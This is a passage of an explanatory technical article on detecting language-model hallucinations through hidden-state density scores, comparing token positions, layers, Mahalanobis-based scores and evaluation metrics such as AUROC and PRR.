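# Which tokens and layers to score when detecting hallucinations by hidden-state density in decoder-only language models

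## What does a hidden-state density detector measure?

A hidden-state density detector flags text that a large language model has probably got wrong. As the model writes an answer, it computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each word or piece of a word. The detector compares these vectors with a stored collection of vectors from other text and gives a high score to an answer whose vectors lie far from that collection. It is meant to catch hallucinations, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) defines as content that is factually incorrect or has no grounding in the context supplied. The method adds little computation because the model already produces the vectors while writing the answer. However, it requires a suitable collection for comparison and access to the model's internals, which commercial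 chatbots seldom offer.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A decoder-only model, the kind behind most current chatbots, writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. This computation runs through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-3-8B. Each layer produces one vector for each token position, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The vector has 4,096 entries in Llama-3-8B, compared with 2,048 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5,120 in a 14-billion-parameter one (*Grounding Probes*, 2026).

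Within a layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions. Decoder-only models use causal attention, which means the update at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. In the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost two million pounds", the hidden state at "cost" can carry information about "1932", but the state at "bridge" would be the same if the date were 1832.

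So the hidden state at a token may contain traces of earlier mistakes, but not of later ones. However, the model computes the probabilities for the date from the state at "in", so that state can reflect uncertainty about what comes next, even though it contains nothing about the date finally printed.

### Distance from a reference set

Hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes ordinary distance a poor guide to what is unusual. Mahalanobis distance (MD) corrects for this. The user collects hidden states from a reference set at some layer $l$ and estimates their mean $\mu_l$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_l$, which records how widely they spread in each direction. A new hidden state $h$ then scores

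$$\mathrm{MD}_l(h) = (h-\mu_l)^{\top}\,\Sigma_l^{-1}\,(h-\mu_l).$$

Strictly, this is the squared distance, but papers on detectors usually omit "squared". For example, if the reference points have mean (0,0) and covariance diag(4,1), their variance is 4 horizontally and 1 vertically. The points (2,0) and (0,2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the first scores 2²/4 = 1 and the second scores 2²/1 = 4, because a vertical step of 2 is rarer in this reference set than a horizontal one.

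The same arithmetic works in thousands of dimensions. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write MD as a sum $\sum_i y_i^2/\lambda_i$, where $y_i$ is the displacement from the mean along the $i$-th principal direction of the reference set and $\lambda_i$ is the variance there. Each term is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean along that direction. The word "density" comes from MD's link to the Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. If the reference vectors follow one, the negative logarithm of the probability density at $h$ is half the MD plus a constant, so a high MD means that $h$ lies in a region with few reference vectors.

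Under a Gaussian, each term in the sum is the square of a standard normal variable, with mean 1 and variance 2. In $d$ dimensions, MD therefore averages $d$, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. For a model with 4,096-dimensional states, that is about 4,096 ± 91, so a score of 4,100 is ordinary. MD can miss a large deviation along a single direction, because a vector five standard deviations out in that direction gains only about 25 points from it, roughly a quarter of the score's standard deviation.

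Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, ran into this problem with images. They took a classifier trained on one set of small photographs, CIFAR-100, and asked MD to pick out photographs from a similar set, CIFAR-10. The outsiders stood out along the 120 directions of largest variance. Along the rest they looked like everything else, and those directions swamped the total. The remedy was relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD), which subtracts the distance to a broader background set:

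$$\mathrm{RMD}_l(h) = \mathrm{MD}_l(h) - \mathrm{MD}^{0}_l(h),$$

where $\mathrm{MD}^{0}_l$ uses the mean and covariance of the background. Suppose that in the two-dimensional case the background has the same mean and covariance diag(4,9). The point (2,0) now scores 1 − 1 = 0 and (0,2) scores 4 − 4/9, or about 3.6. The horizontal direction, in which the two sets spread equally, has dropped out. In the image experiment the subtraction raised the chance that a random outsider outscored a random insider from 75% to 81%.

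For text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) builds the background from large general web collections. It treats a negative RMD as closer to the reference domain and a positive one as outside it. Zero is only a rough border because the formula omits a constant that depends on the two covariances. A detector uses the ranking of the scores.

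Studies disagree on whether the low-variance directions are mere noise. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested a classifier of everyday objects and animals, using photographs of house numbers as the outsiders. The nine directions of largest variance gave a detection score of 88%, while the remaining 503 alone gave 94%, as good as all 512 together. The studies probably disagree because house numbers look nothing like animals, whereas CIFAR-10 closely resembles CIFAR-100. A false sentence in fluent prose is presumably closer to the CIFAR case, which is a reason to try RMD on hallucinations, although this argument relies on an analogy with images.

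Real hidden states are only roughly Gaussian. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) plots values from Llama-3-8B and finds that the inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks have a Gaussian-like shape, with some heavy tails. *Expected Attention* (2025) reports similar results, including a few extreme outliers. In *RDQ* (2026), a paper on model compression, most of Llama-3-8B's layers fail a normality test, and one has a distribution with two peaks. These histograms and tests look at one dimension at a time, while MD depends on the joint distribution across thousands. The figure of 4,096 ± 91 is best treated as a rough guide, and a user should set the alarm threshold on held-out answers.

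The size of the reference set also matters. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer vectors than dimensions it has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance can't be computed. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) confirms that the method performs badly with few examples and proposes shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix.

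A density score measures how unusual a vector is relative to the reference set, not whether the sentence is true. The detector may flag a correct answer on an obscure subject because its vector lies far from the reference set, and miss a routine falsehood whose vector lies near the center. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced a software library for scores of this kind, warns that density methods may miss cases that are ambiguous but close to the reference data. The detector works only to the extent that errors coincide with unusual hidden states, which depends partly on what the reference set contains. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, fill it with hidden states from answers that passed a correctness check, so that being far from the set comes closer to meaning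 "unlike a good answer".

### Where the method came from

The score was developed mainly to detect unfamiliar inputs, so the link between distance and error needs testing. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced it for image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They fitted one Gaussian to each image class, with a shared covariance, and measured the distance to the nearest class. They also combined scores from several layers, using weights learned from validation examples. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) applied the score to text classifiers to detect requests that a dialogue system had no category for. A year later, Ren and Luo's group applied it to summarisation and translation models. For example, they gave Reddit stories to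 a summariser trained on BBC articles. Using the same score to catch a wrong date in an answer to an ordinary question is harder.

### The choices a user faces

A classifier has one obvious vector to score for each input, usually the one just before its final decision. A text generator produces a hidden state at every layer for each token, so a 100-token answer from a 32-layer model has 3,200 hidden states, and the user has to decide which of them to score. The detector's readout is this choice of token positions and layer.

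One decision about positions is fairly easy. *Grounding Probes* throws away the tokens of the question and the source passage, because faithful and unfaithful answers to the same prompt share them. Causal attention makes the case stronger, since the hidden states on a shared prompt are identical whatever answer follows. Among the answer's own tokens the options diverge:

- A mean-pooled score averages the token vectors and computes one distance, which was the early practice and has often done little better than chance on decoder-only models.
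- A last-token score uses only the final token, relying on causal attention to have gathered up what went before.
- A per-token score computes a distance at every token and may average the distances afterwards.

Ren and Luo's group used hidden states from the final layer, while later work on decoder-only models has often favoured middle layers. A user can also score several layers and combine the results with a plain average or with weights fitted to labelled answers, though fitting the weights makes the detector supervised. The reference vectors have to be computed in the same way as the vectors being scored. Averages of many token vectors vary less than single token vectors, so a covariance estimated from one kind gives misleading distances for the other.

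### Response, claim and span

Detectors also differ in what they are meant to flag. Suppose a model writes this about an invented novelist: "Ruth Ellery was born in Leeds in 1931. She trained as a chemist and published her first novel in 1958." Only the birth year is wrong, and it should be 1934.

Response-level detection gives the two sentences a single score. *D-Score* (2026) defines the aim as identifying texts with at least one false or unsupported claim, so the detector should flag this biography, but the score doesn't show that the date is the problem.

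Claim-level detection first breaks the text into statements that can be checked separately: that Ellery was born in Leeds, that she was born in 1931, that she trained as a chemist, and that her first novel appeared in 1958. Only the claim about 1931 is false. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, represent each claim as a set of token positions, so that a detector can score those tokens alone. These sets may overlap. The true and false claims about Ellery's birth share the words "Ruth Ellery was born" and differ by only a token or two.

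Span-level detection has to mark the hallucinated text, here the tokens of "1931", and ideally nothing else. Causal attention makes this harder because the hidden state of every later token can carry information about the date. A raised score at "chemist" might therefore be caused by the wrong year, even if "chemist" is correct.

### Two ways of grading a detector

Most comparisons use one of two numbers. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, suppose two wrong answers have MD scores of 4,310 and 4,120, and two right answers have scores of 4,190 and 4,050. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible wrong-right pairs, all but 4,120 against 4,190, so the AUROC is 0.75.

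The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) asks how much the remaining answers improve as the user discards the most suspicious ones. It compares the detector with random rejection and with an oracle that always discards the worst answer first:

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{detector}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each AUC is the area under a curve that plots the average quality of the kept answers against the share of answers rejected. For the same four answers, the share of kept answers that are correct is as follows.

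| Answers rejected | Detector | Oracle | Random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The gains over random in the first three rows, a rough approximation of the area, sum to 0.17 for the detector and 0.67 for the oracle. The PRR is their ratio, 0.25. A PRR of 0 means the detector does no better than random, 1 means it matches the oracle, and a negative value means it tends to discard the good answers first.

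Including the table's last row raises the PRR to 0.57 without changing the ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) counts only the first 50% of rejections for this reason, and PRRs computed with different cut-offs are not comparable. PRR has the practical advantage of accepting graded quality scores, such as how well a summary matches its source, whereas AUROC requires every item to be labelled right or wrong. Vashurin and colleagues point out that researchers have often chosen the threshold between right and wrong rather arbitrarily.

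## What is lost when a response is averaged into one vector?

The mean-pooled score is the simplest way to apply Mahalanobis distance to generated text, but it has mostly failed on decoder-only models. Its PRR was near or below zero on six of the seven tasks in the main benchmark. Averaging discards differences between a response's tokens that might reveal a local error, but the method has other weaknesses that could also explain the poor results.

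### Computing the score

Suppose a response has $N$ tokens, with hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_N$ at some layer. The user leaves out the prompt and averages the rest:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i .$$

The full procedure is:

1. Run the model on a set of reference prompts and record the hidden state of every token it generates.
2. Average the hidden states within each response, so that 1,000 responses give 1,000 vectors.
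3. Estimate a mean and a covariance from those averaged vectors.
4. Average the new response in the same way and compute its MD.

A four-token answer and a 200-token answer each become one vector with one distance. Vashurin and colleagues take the vectors from the final layer. For RMD, the user repeats the first three steps on background text and subtracts the second distance. Their benchmark also includes robust density estimation (RDE), which compresses the averaged vectors to the directions in which they vary most. RDE then estimates the covariance from the most tightly clustered part of the reference set, so that a few odd responses don't distort it.

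LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance* returns the square root of the MD defined earlier, which leaves the ranking of responses, and therefore the PRR, unchanged. But *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.relative_mahalanobis_distance* computes RMD by subtracting one square root from another, which can change the ranking. For example, a response with squared distances of 100 to the reference set and 81 to the background has an RMD of 19, so it ranks above a response with 25 and 9, whose RMD is 16. With square roots, the scores become 1 and 2, and the second response ranks higher.

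### Results on decoder-only models

Vashurin and colleagues tested two models that had not been instruction-tuned, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B v0.2. They set aside 1,000 training examples per task for methods that need a reference set. Four of the tasks involved question answering: CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), TriviaQA (trivia without a source text), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and GSM8k (school math problems).

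The table gives PRR over the first 50% of rejections, for Stable LM and then Mistral. The last row is sequence probability, a simple baseline that flags an answer if the model assigned it a low probability.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8k | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD | −0.03 / −0.04 | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.02 / −0.04 | 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| RMD | 0.00 / −0.05 | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.13 / −0.11 | 0.29 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.02 |
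| RDE | −0.02 / 0.03 | −0.04 / −0.04 | 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.36 | 0.10 / 0.14 |
| Sequence probability | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.48 |

GSM8k raises MD's averages, which would otherwise be −0.06 on Stable LM and −0.07 on Mistral. The −0.14 on TriviaQA is probably not noise, since the benchmark's margins of error are about 0.01. Rejecting the most distant answers on TriviaQA would have worked slightly worse than rejecting answers at random. Subtracting the background distance didn't help on question answering.

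On GSM8k, combining the distance with sequence probability improved on sequence probability alone. The hybrid reached 0.50 on Stable LM, the best result of any method for that model and task, but the gain on Mistral was only 0.01.

The other three tasks were news summarisation (XSum) and translation from French and German. MD and RMD had PRRs between −0.05 and 0.11 on all three. RDE's PRR fell to −0.59 on Stable LM's summaries when they were scored with AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual agreement. That result is limited evidence against RDE, because the summaries averaged only 0.03 on AlignScore, which left little good output for any detector to keep.

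The failure on translation is more informative, because sequence probability reached 0.31 to 0.50 on that task when outputs were scored with COMET, a standard measure of translation quality.

Vazhentsev and colleagues ran a similar comparison on eleven datasets with two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. MD, RMD and RDE on averaged vectors again had PRRs near or below zero in most cases, and using vectors from an inner layer did not help. GSM8k was again the exception, but even there the three scores did not beat sequence probability, which had a PRR of about 0.4 on both models.

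### The scatter that averaging removes

A short derivation shows exactly what the average leaves out. Keep the reference mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ fixed, and split each token's displacement into two parts:

$$h_i-\mu = (h_i-\bar h) + (\bar h-\mu).$$

Substituting this into the MD formula and averaging over the tokens gives two squared terms and a cross term:

$$\frac{2}{N}\,(\bar h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\bar h).$$

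The cross term is zero because deviations from an average always sum to zero. That leaves

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{MD}(h_i) = \mathrm{MD}(\bar h) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\bar h)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h_i-\bar h).$$

The last term is the scatter of the tokens around their own average. It can't be negative, so the average per-token distance is never smaller than the distance of the averaged vector.

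Suppose a response has tokens at (3,0), (−3,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), the reference mean is (0,0) and the covariance is the identity matrix. The tokens' squared distances from the mean are 9, 9, 1 and 1, which average 5. The averaged vector is (0,0), which scores 0, so the average of 5 comes entirely from scatter among the tokens. A response with four tokens at exactly (0,0) has the same averaged vector, and so the same mean-pooled score, whatever covariance the detector uses. If all four tokens were instead at (2,1), each token and the averaged vector would score 5, and averaging would lose nothing.

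The identity uses one covariance for both scores, but a working mean-pooled detector estimates its covariance from averaged vectors. An idealised calculation can instead use the correct covariance for each kind of vector, assuming a 20-token response of independent Gaussian tokens in 4,096 dimensions. If one wrong token is displaced far enough to add 400 to its own MD, the mean-pooled score and the average per-token score both rise by 400/20 = 20. Across ordinary responses, however, the standard deviation is about 91 for the mean-pooled score and only about 20 for the per-token average. The error therefore raises the mean-pooled score by about a fifth of a standard deviation and the per-token average by about one standard deviation.

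Mean pooling has the advantage instead if all 20 tokens shift in the same direction. If the shift adds 20 to each token's MD, the per-token average again rises by 20, but the mean-pooled score rises by 400, because averaging preserves the shared shift and cancels most of the random variation.

Averaging should therefore work well for responses that are unusual throughout, such as summaries of an unfamiliar kind of document, a task close to the one the score came from. It should work badly for a fluent biography with one wrong year. Real tokens in the same response have a lot in common, so the true differences are probably smaller than in this calculation. GSM8k might involve a shared shift, since an early mistake in a solution affects every later step, but neither study tests this.

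Lost scatter can't explain all the failures, because a one-token answer has no scatter to lose. Vashurin and colleagues report that for outputs of one or two characters, which can hardly contain more than a couple of tokens, MD had a PRR of 0.12 and RMD −0.10, compared with 0.71 for sequence probability. The score worked best on GSM8k, where the reference solutions have a mean length of about 129 tokens and averaging can discard the most scatter.

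### Too few reference vectors

Averaging also shrinks the reference set. At 129 tokens each, 2,000 responses would supply about 258,000 token vectors, but averaging leaves only 2,000. Because the deviations of these vectors from their mean sum to zero, they span at most 1,999 directions. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096-dimensional hidden states, so at least 2,097 directions have no variance in the reference set, and the covariance matrix has no inverse. Neither study varies the number of reference vectors for the mean-pooled score, so it is an inference that this shortage harms the detector.

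LM-Polygraph's method of inverting the covariance matrix makes the inference more plausible. Before inverting the matrix, the software adds a small constant to the variance in every direction. It starts with $10^{-15}$ and multiplies by ten, up to 0.1, until none of the computed variances is negative. It applies no shrinkage.

Because the search stops at the first constant that passes, the variance in an empty direction can be tiny, and its size depends partly on rounding errors. MD divides the squared displacement in each direction by the variance in that direction. If the constant is $10^{-6}$, a displacement of 0.01 in an empty direction adds $0.01^2/10^{-6}=100$ to the squared distance, while a displacement of 1 in a direction with variance 1 adds only 1. Almost any new response has some component in the empty directions, so the score may mainly measure how far the response's averaged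 vector lies from the space that the reference averages span.

The results only partly fit this explanation. Vazhentsev and colleagues had 5,000 training responses for CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and SciQ (science questions), which is enough for an invertible covariance in 4,096 dimensions. They had 2,000 for GSM8k, which is too few, yet GSM8k was the task on which the averaged vectors worked. Vashurin and colleagues got useful scores on GSM8k with 1,000 training responses.

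Even 5,000 vectors are few for so many dimensions. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts that the smallest estimated variance would be about 0.009. MD would then give the direction with that estimate about 110 times its proper weight.

RDE drops the low-variance directions before it computes a distance, so comparing it with MD gives a rough check on whether poorly estimated directions hurt MD. On MMLU, RDE had PRRs of 0.14 and 0.23 where MD had −0.02 and −0.04, so these directions may explain some of MD's poor performance there. On TriviaQA, the PRR rose only from −0.14 with MD to −0.04 with RDE. RDE also estimates the covariance differently, so even the MMLU gain is hard to attribute to dropping those directions.

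### Sensitivity to length

Averages of many tokens vary less than averages of a few, so the score may partly track response length. Suppose the tokens were independent draws from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Their average would have covariance $\Sigma/N$, and its expected distance under the token covariance would be

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{MD}(\bar h)] = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\Sigma}{N}\right) = \frac{d}{N},$$

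where $d$ is the number of dimensions and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. By the scatter identity, the remaining $d(1-1/N)$ is scatter.

In 4,096 dimensions, a one-token answer would score 4,096 on average, a four-token answer 1,024 and a six-token answer 683. Under the same assumptions, the standard deviation among four-token answers would be about 23, so two extra tokens would change the score more than almost any difference in content. At 129 tokens, the expected score would be about 32, and ten more tokens would lower it by about 2.

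The effect on real detectors is again an inference, and assuming that tokens are independent exaggerates it. Tokens in one answer share a subject, so their average approaches the reference mean more slowly than $1/N$ implies. Estimating the covariance from averaged vectors changes the scale, but the problem remains if the reference set mixes short and long responses, because the short ones still vary more.

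This kind of bias would affect short-answer tasks most, because one extra token changes the length of a short answer proportionally more. If shorter answers were also more often correct, the detector would reject correct answers first and the PRR would fall below zero, as it did on TriviaQA.

The benchmark's results by length don't show whether length is the only problem. MD had a negative PRR in six of seven length bands, down to −0.48 for outputs of 7 to 24 characters. If length were the only problem, comparing outputs of similar length should have brought the PRR closer to zero. But that band still covers a threefold range of lengths, and the bands combine several tasks and both models, whose distances may not be on the same scale.

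### Three differences that change together

Vazhentsev and colleagues found that per-token MD beat mean-pooled MD on every dataset except SamSum, a set of chat conversations to summarise. This comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, because their main per-token detector also has many more reference vectors and, unlike the mean-pooled one, takes them only from responses that passed a correctness check.

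That check improved the per-token scores substantially, by 0.2 to 0.3 PRR, on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The study also includes an unfiltered per-token version, which uses the same reference responses as the averaged version. The two still differ in both averaging and number of vectors, so comparing them can't separate those effects.

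Some tasks may not need a clean reference set. Vashurin and colleagues don't describe filtering reference answers for correctness, and Mistral solved only 38% of the GSM8k test problems. If its reference answers were about as accurate, most of them were wrong, yet Mistral's best density scores were on GSM8k.

A fairly small experiment could separate the effect of averaging from the effect of having fewer reference vectors. Drawing one random token from each of 2,000 responses would give a per-token reference set with the same limit of 1,999 directions as the averaged one. If per-token scores kept their advantage, the number of vectors would not be the main cause of the gap. Building the mean-pooled reference set from correct responses alone would show how much filtering for correctness contributes. Without such tests, the poor results are a good reason to avoid mean-pooled MD on short answers,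 but they don't show that averaging removes all information about an error, since classifiers trained with labels can sometimes find errors in averaged vectors.

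## Is the last token, or the token that states the answer, a better place to read?

Detectors that score a single token instead of averaging usually use the last one. But error detection tends to work better at the token that states the answer, or just after it, especially when the response continues past the answer. Most of the evidence for this comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states labeled by whether the answer was correct. It shows where information about errors is available, but not whether Mahalanobis distance can detect it there.

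### The argument for the last token

The last-token score of an $N$-token response is $\mathrm{MD}_l(h_N)$, computed against the final-token states of other responses. The main reason to use it is that, under causal attention, only the final position can draw on the whole response. An average gives equal weight to early tokens, whose states contain nothing about what came later. Using one token also avoids the problem that averages over more tokens vary less.

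However, the last token's hidden state may not retain the information needed to detect an error. The model uses that state to predict the next token, and a wrong date ten words back may have little bearing on that prediction. The last token may also be a full stop, or any word if the response hits a length limit, so part of the distance may reflect which token came last.

The last-token score also gets only one vector from each reference response, so its covariance is as hard to estimate as the mean-pooled score's. Vazhentsev and colleagues mention proposals to use the last or the first generated token but doubt that either will always work, because the informative tokens are likely to vary with the task.

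### EigenScore: last tokens without a reference set

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, use last-token states differently. Their EigenScore measures how much the model's answers to one question differ from each other:

1. Sample $K$ answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues use 10.
2. Take the last token's hidden state at the middle layer for each answer, and subtract from each vector the mean of its own entries.
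3. Put the inner products between these vectors into a $K \times K$ matrix $G$.
4. Compute

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(G+\alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i ,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G+\alpha I$ and $\alpha = 0.001$ keeps the logarithms finite.

A higher score means more disagreement between the answers. Suppose there are two answers, and each centred vector has length 1. If the vectors are identical, $G$ has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the score is (ln 2.001 + ln 0.001)/2, or about −3.1. If they are at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score is about 0.

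Mahalanobis distance (MD) compares an answer with answers to other questions, while EigenScore compares it with other answers to the same question. EigenScore therefore needs no reference set, but it requires ten generations instead of one. If the model gives the same answer ten times, EigenScore is low whether or not the answer is correct, so it misses repeated errors. MD might still flag a repeated wrong answer as unusual, but it may also raise a false alarm on a correct answer about an obscure subject. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, accordingly classes EigenScore as a measure of consistency.

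On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.804 on CoQA and 0.815 on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages. Lexical similarity, which only measures how much the sampled answers overlap in wording, scored about 0.75 on both. On TriviaQA, both methods scored 0.83. Vazhentsev and colleagues later tested them on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, and both had a PRR of 0.62, compared with 0.69 for sequence probability. Much of EigenScore's success probably comes from sampling several answers, so its results are weak evidence that the last token is a good place to measure a distance.

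Chen and colleagues also compared last-token states with averaged ones and concluded that the last token retains more information about truthfulness. But they took the last-token states from layer 17 and the averaged states from the final layer, so the difference could be due to position, layer, or both.

### Stopping at the end of the first sentence

The last token is sometimes a poor place to read because the model has already answered and kept writing. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked which corner of Missouri is home to the radio station WMBH. The model answered "The Ozark Mountains." It then repeated that location in a full sentence, began to repeat it again, and ran out of tokens at the word "of". A last-token score would use the hidden state at "of".

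Their remedy is to read the last token of the first sentence. A simple rule finds the first full stop that isn't part of a decimal number, an abbreviation, an initial or an ellipsis. In the Missouri example, it picks the full stop right after "Mountains". With causal attention, later text can't change the state at that position, so the user doesn't have to run the model again.

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on five question-answering datasets: CoQA, SQuAD, TriviaQA, PsiLoQA and HotpotQA. PsiLoQA supplies a passage with each question, while the researchers used HotpotQA without passages. The prompts asked for answers as brief as possible, with a limit of 30 tokens. For each dataset, the researchers trained a small neural network on hidden states from 9,000 labelled answers, all taken from one layer that a label-free rule selected. The table gives the AUROC at each position.

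| Dataset | Llama, last token | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, last token | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SQuAD | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

The gain was much larger for Llama-Instruct because it often kept writing until it reached the 30-token limit. Mistral-7B-Instruct usually stopped after one sentence, so the two positions were often nearly the same. Three Llama models without instruction tuning, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, gained 0.07 to 0.08 on average. The layer rule was applied separately to each position, which could have affected the comparison, but choosing layers by the probe's validation loss gave Llama-Instruct almost exactly the same gain.

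Cutting the answers after the first sentence also helped methods that use no hidden states. On Llama-Instruct, detection scores rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for lexical similarity and from 0.53 to 0.75 for semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. EigenScore, which does read hidden states, improved from 0.55 to 0.78. The extra text therefore seems to harm detection in general, regardless of its effect on the last hidden state.

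Two measures of class separation support the idea that the earlier position is cleaner. For Llama-Instruct on TriviaQA, Fisher separation, which compares the variance between the correct and incorrect groups with the variance within them, rose about fourteenfold, from 0.0013 to 0.0185. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when vectors lie closer to their own group than to the other, rose from 0.006 to 0.101. Wang and colleagues describe both improvements as consistent across datasets, but the silhouette score on HotpotQA fell slightly, from −0.0001 to −0.0011.

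Even at 0.0185, the variance between the groups is only about 2% of the variance within them, so correct and incorrect answers still overlap heavily. A probe can learn to give most weight to the few directions that separate them, but Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction.

The first-sentence rule depends on the model answering straight away. A worked solution to a math problem usually gives the answer at the end, so the first sentence would be the wrong place to look. The rule also can't catch later mistakes. If the biography of Ruth Ellery had the wrong publication date in its second sentence, no hidden state in the first sentence could reflect the error.

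Some answers are also hard to label. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama-Instruct began with "No" and finished with "So the answer is yes". The first sentence and the last token belong to opposite answers, so whether the response counts as correct depends on which answer the grader accepts.

### The token that states the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, define the exact-answer tokens as those that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring any text that follows. In a response that begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

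They trained linear probes on four 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and ten datasets, without limiting the length of the answers. They used validation data to select the layer separately for each position. The table shows AUROC for three of the datasets, with the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B first and Llama 3 8B second. Winobias tests which person a pronoun refers to, and Math consists of word problems.

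| Position | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Last exact-answer token | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
| Second-to-last token of response | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.74 / 0.79 |
| Last token of response | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.82 |

The exact-answer token was best in all six cases. Its lead over the last token ranged from 0.02 for Llama on TriviaQA to 0.18 for Mistral on Math. When Orgad and colleagues probed each position in the response, detection was good just after the question, declined as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and improved again near the end. They report this pattern for nearly all of their models and datasets.

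The last exact-answer token worked better than the first one or the token just before the answer, and about as well as the token right after the answer. A name such as "Hartford" may span several tokens, and only the hidden state at the last of these is computed from the whole name. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* looks at a related effect of position within longer false spans.

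The good result for the token after the answer may explain why the first-sentence rule works. When a model answers "The Ozark Mountains." and then keeps writing, the first full stop is that token. The rule would be an easy way to find nearly the same position, at least for short answers.

Finding the exact answer is harder in general. For open questions, Orgad and colleagues first searched the response for the known correct answer. If it wasn't there, they prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct to copy out the part that answered the question, with up to five attempts. Wang and colleagues object that a detector in real use doesn't have the correct answer, and that a second model adds computation.

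The procedure does use the known answer to find the exact answer in the output, but it doesn't have to. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA responses, each of the four models extracted the exact answer from its own output 95% to 99% of the time. Extraction still takes an extra generation, and TriviaQA answers are short and easy to find, whereas a long biography has no single exact answer.

The search procedure may also inflate the exact-answer token's scores. On open questions, it locates correct answers mainly by matching the known answer and incorrect ones mainly with a language model. The two methods might mark slightly different stretches of text, and a probe could learn that difference instead of anything about truth. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the exact-answer token also leads on Winobias, where Orgad and colleagues locate the few possible answers with fixed rules.

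A detector could instead learn which tokens to score. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) trains token selection and error detection together. This requires labelling whole responses, but not marking the exact answer in each one.

### Before or after the answer

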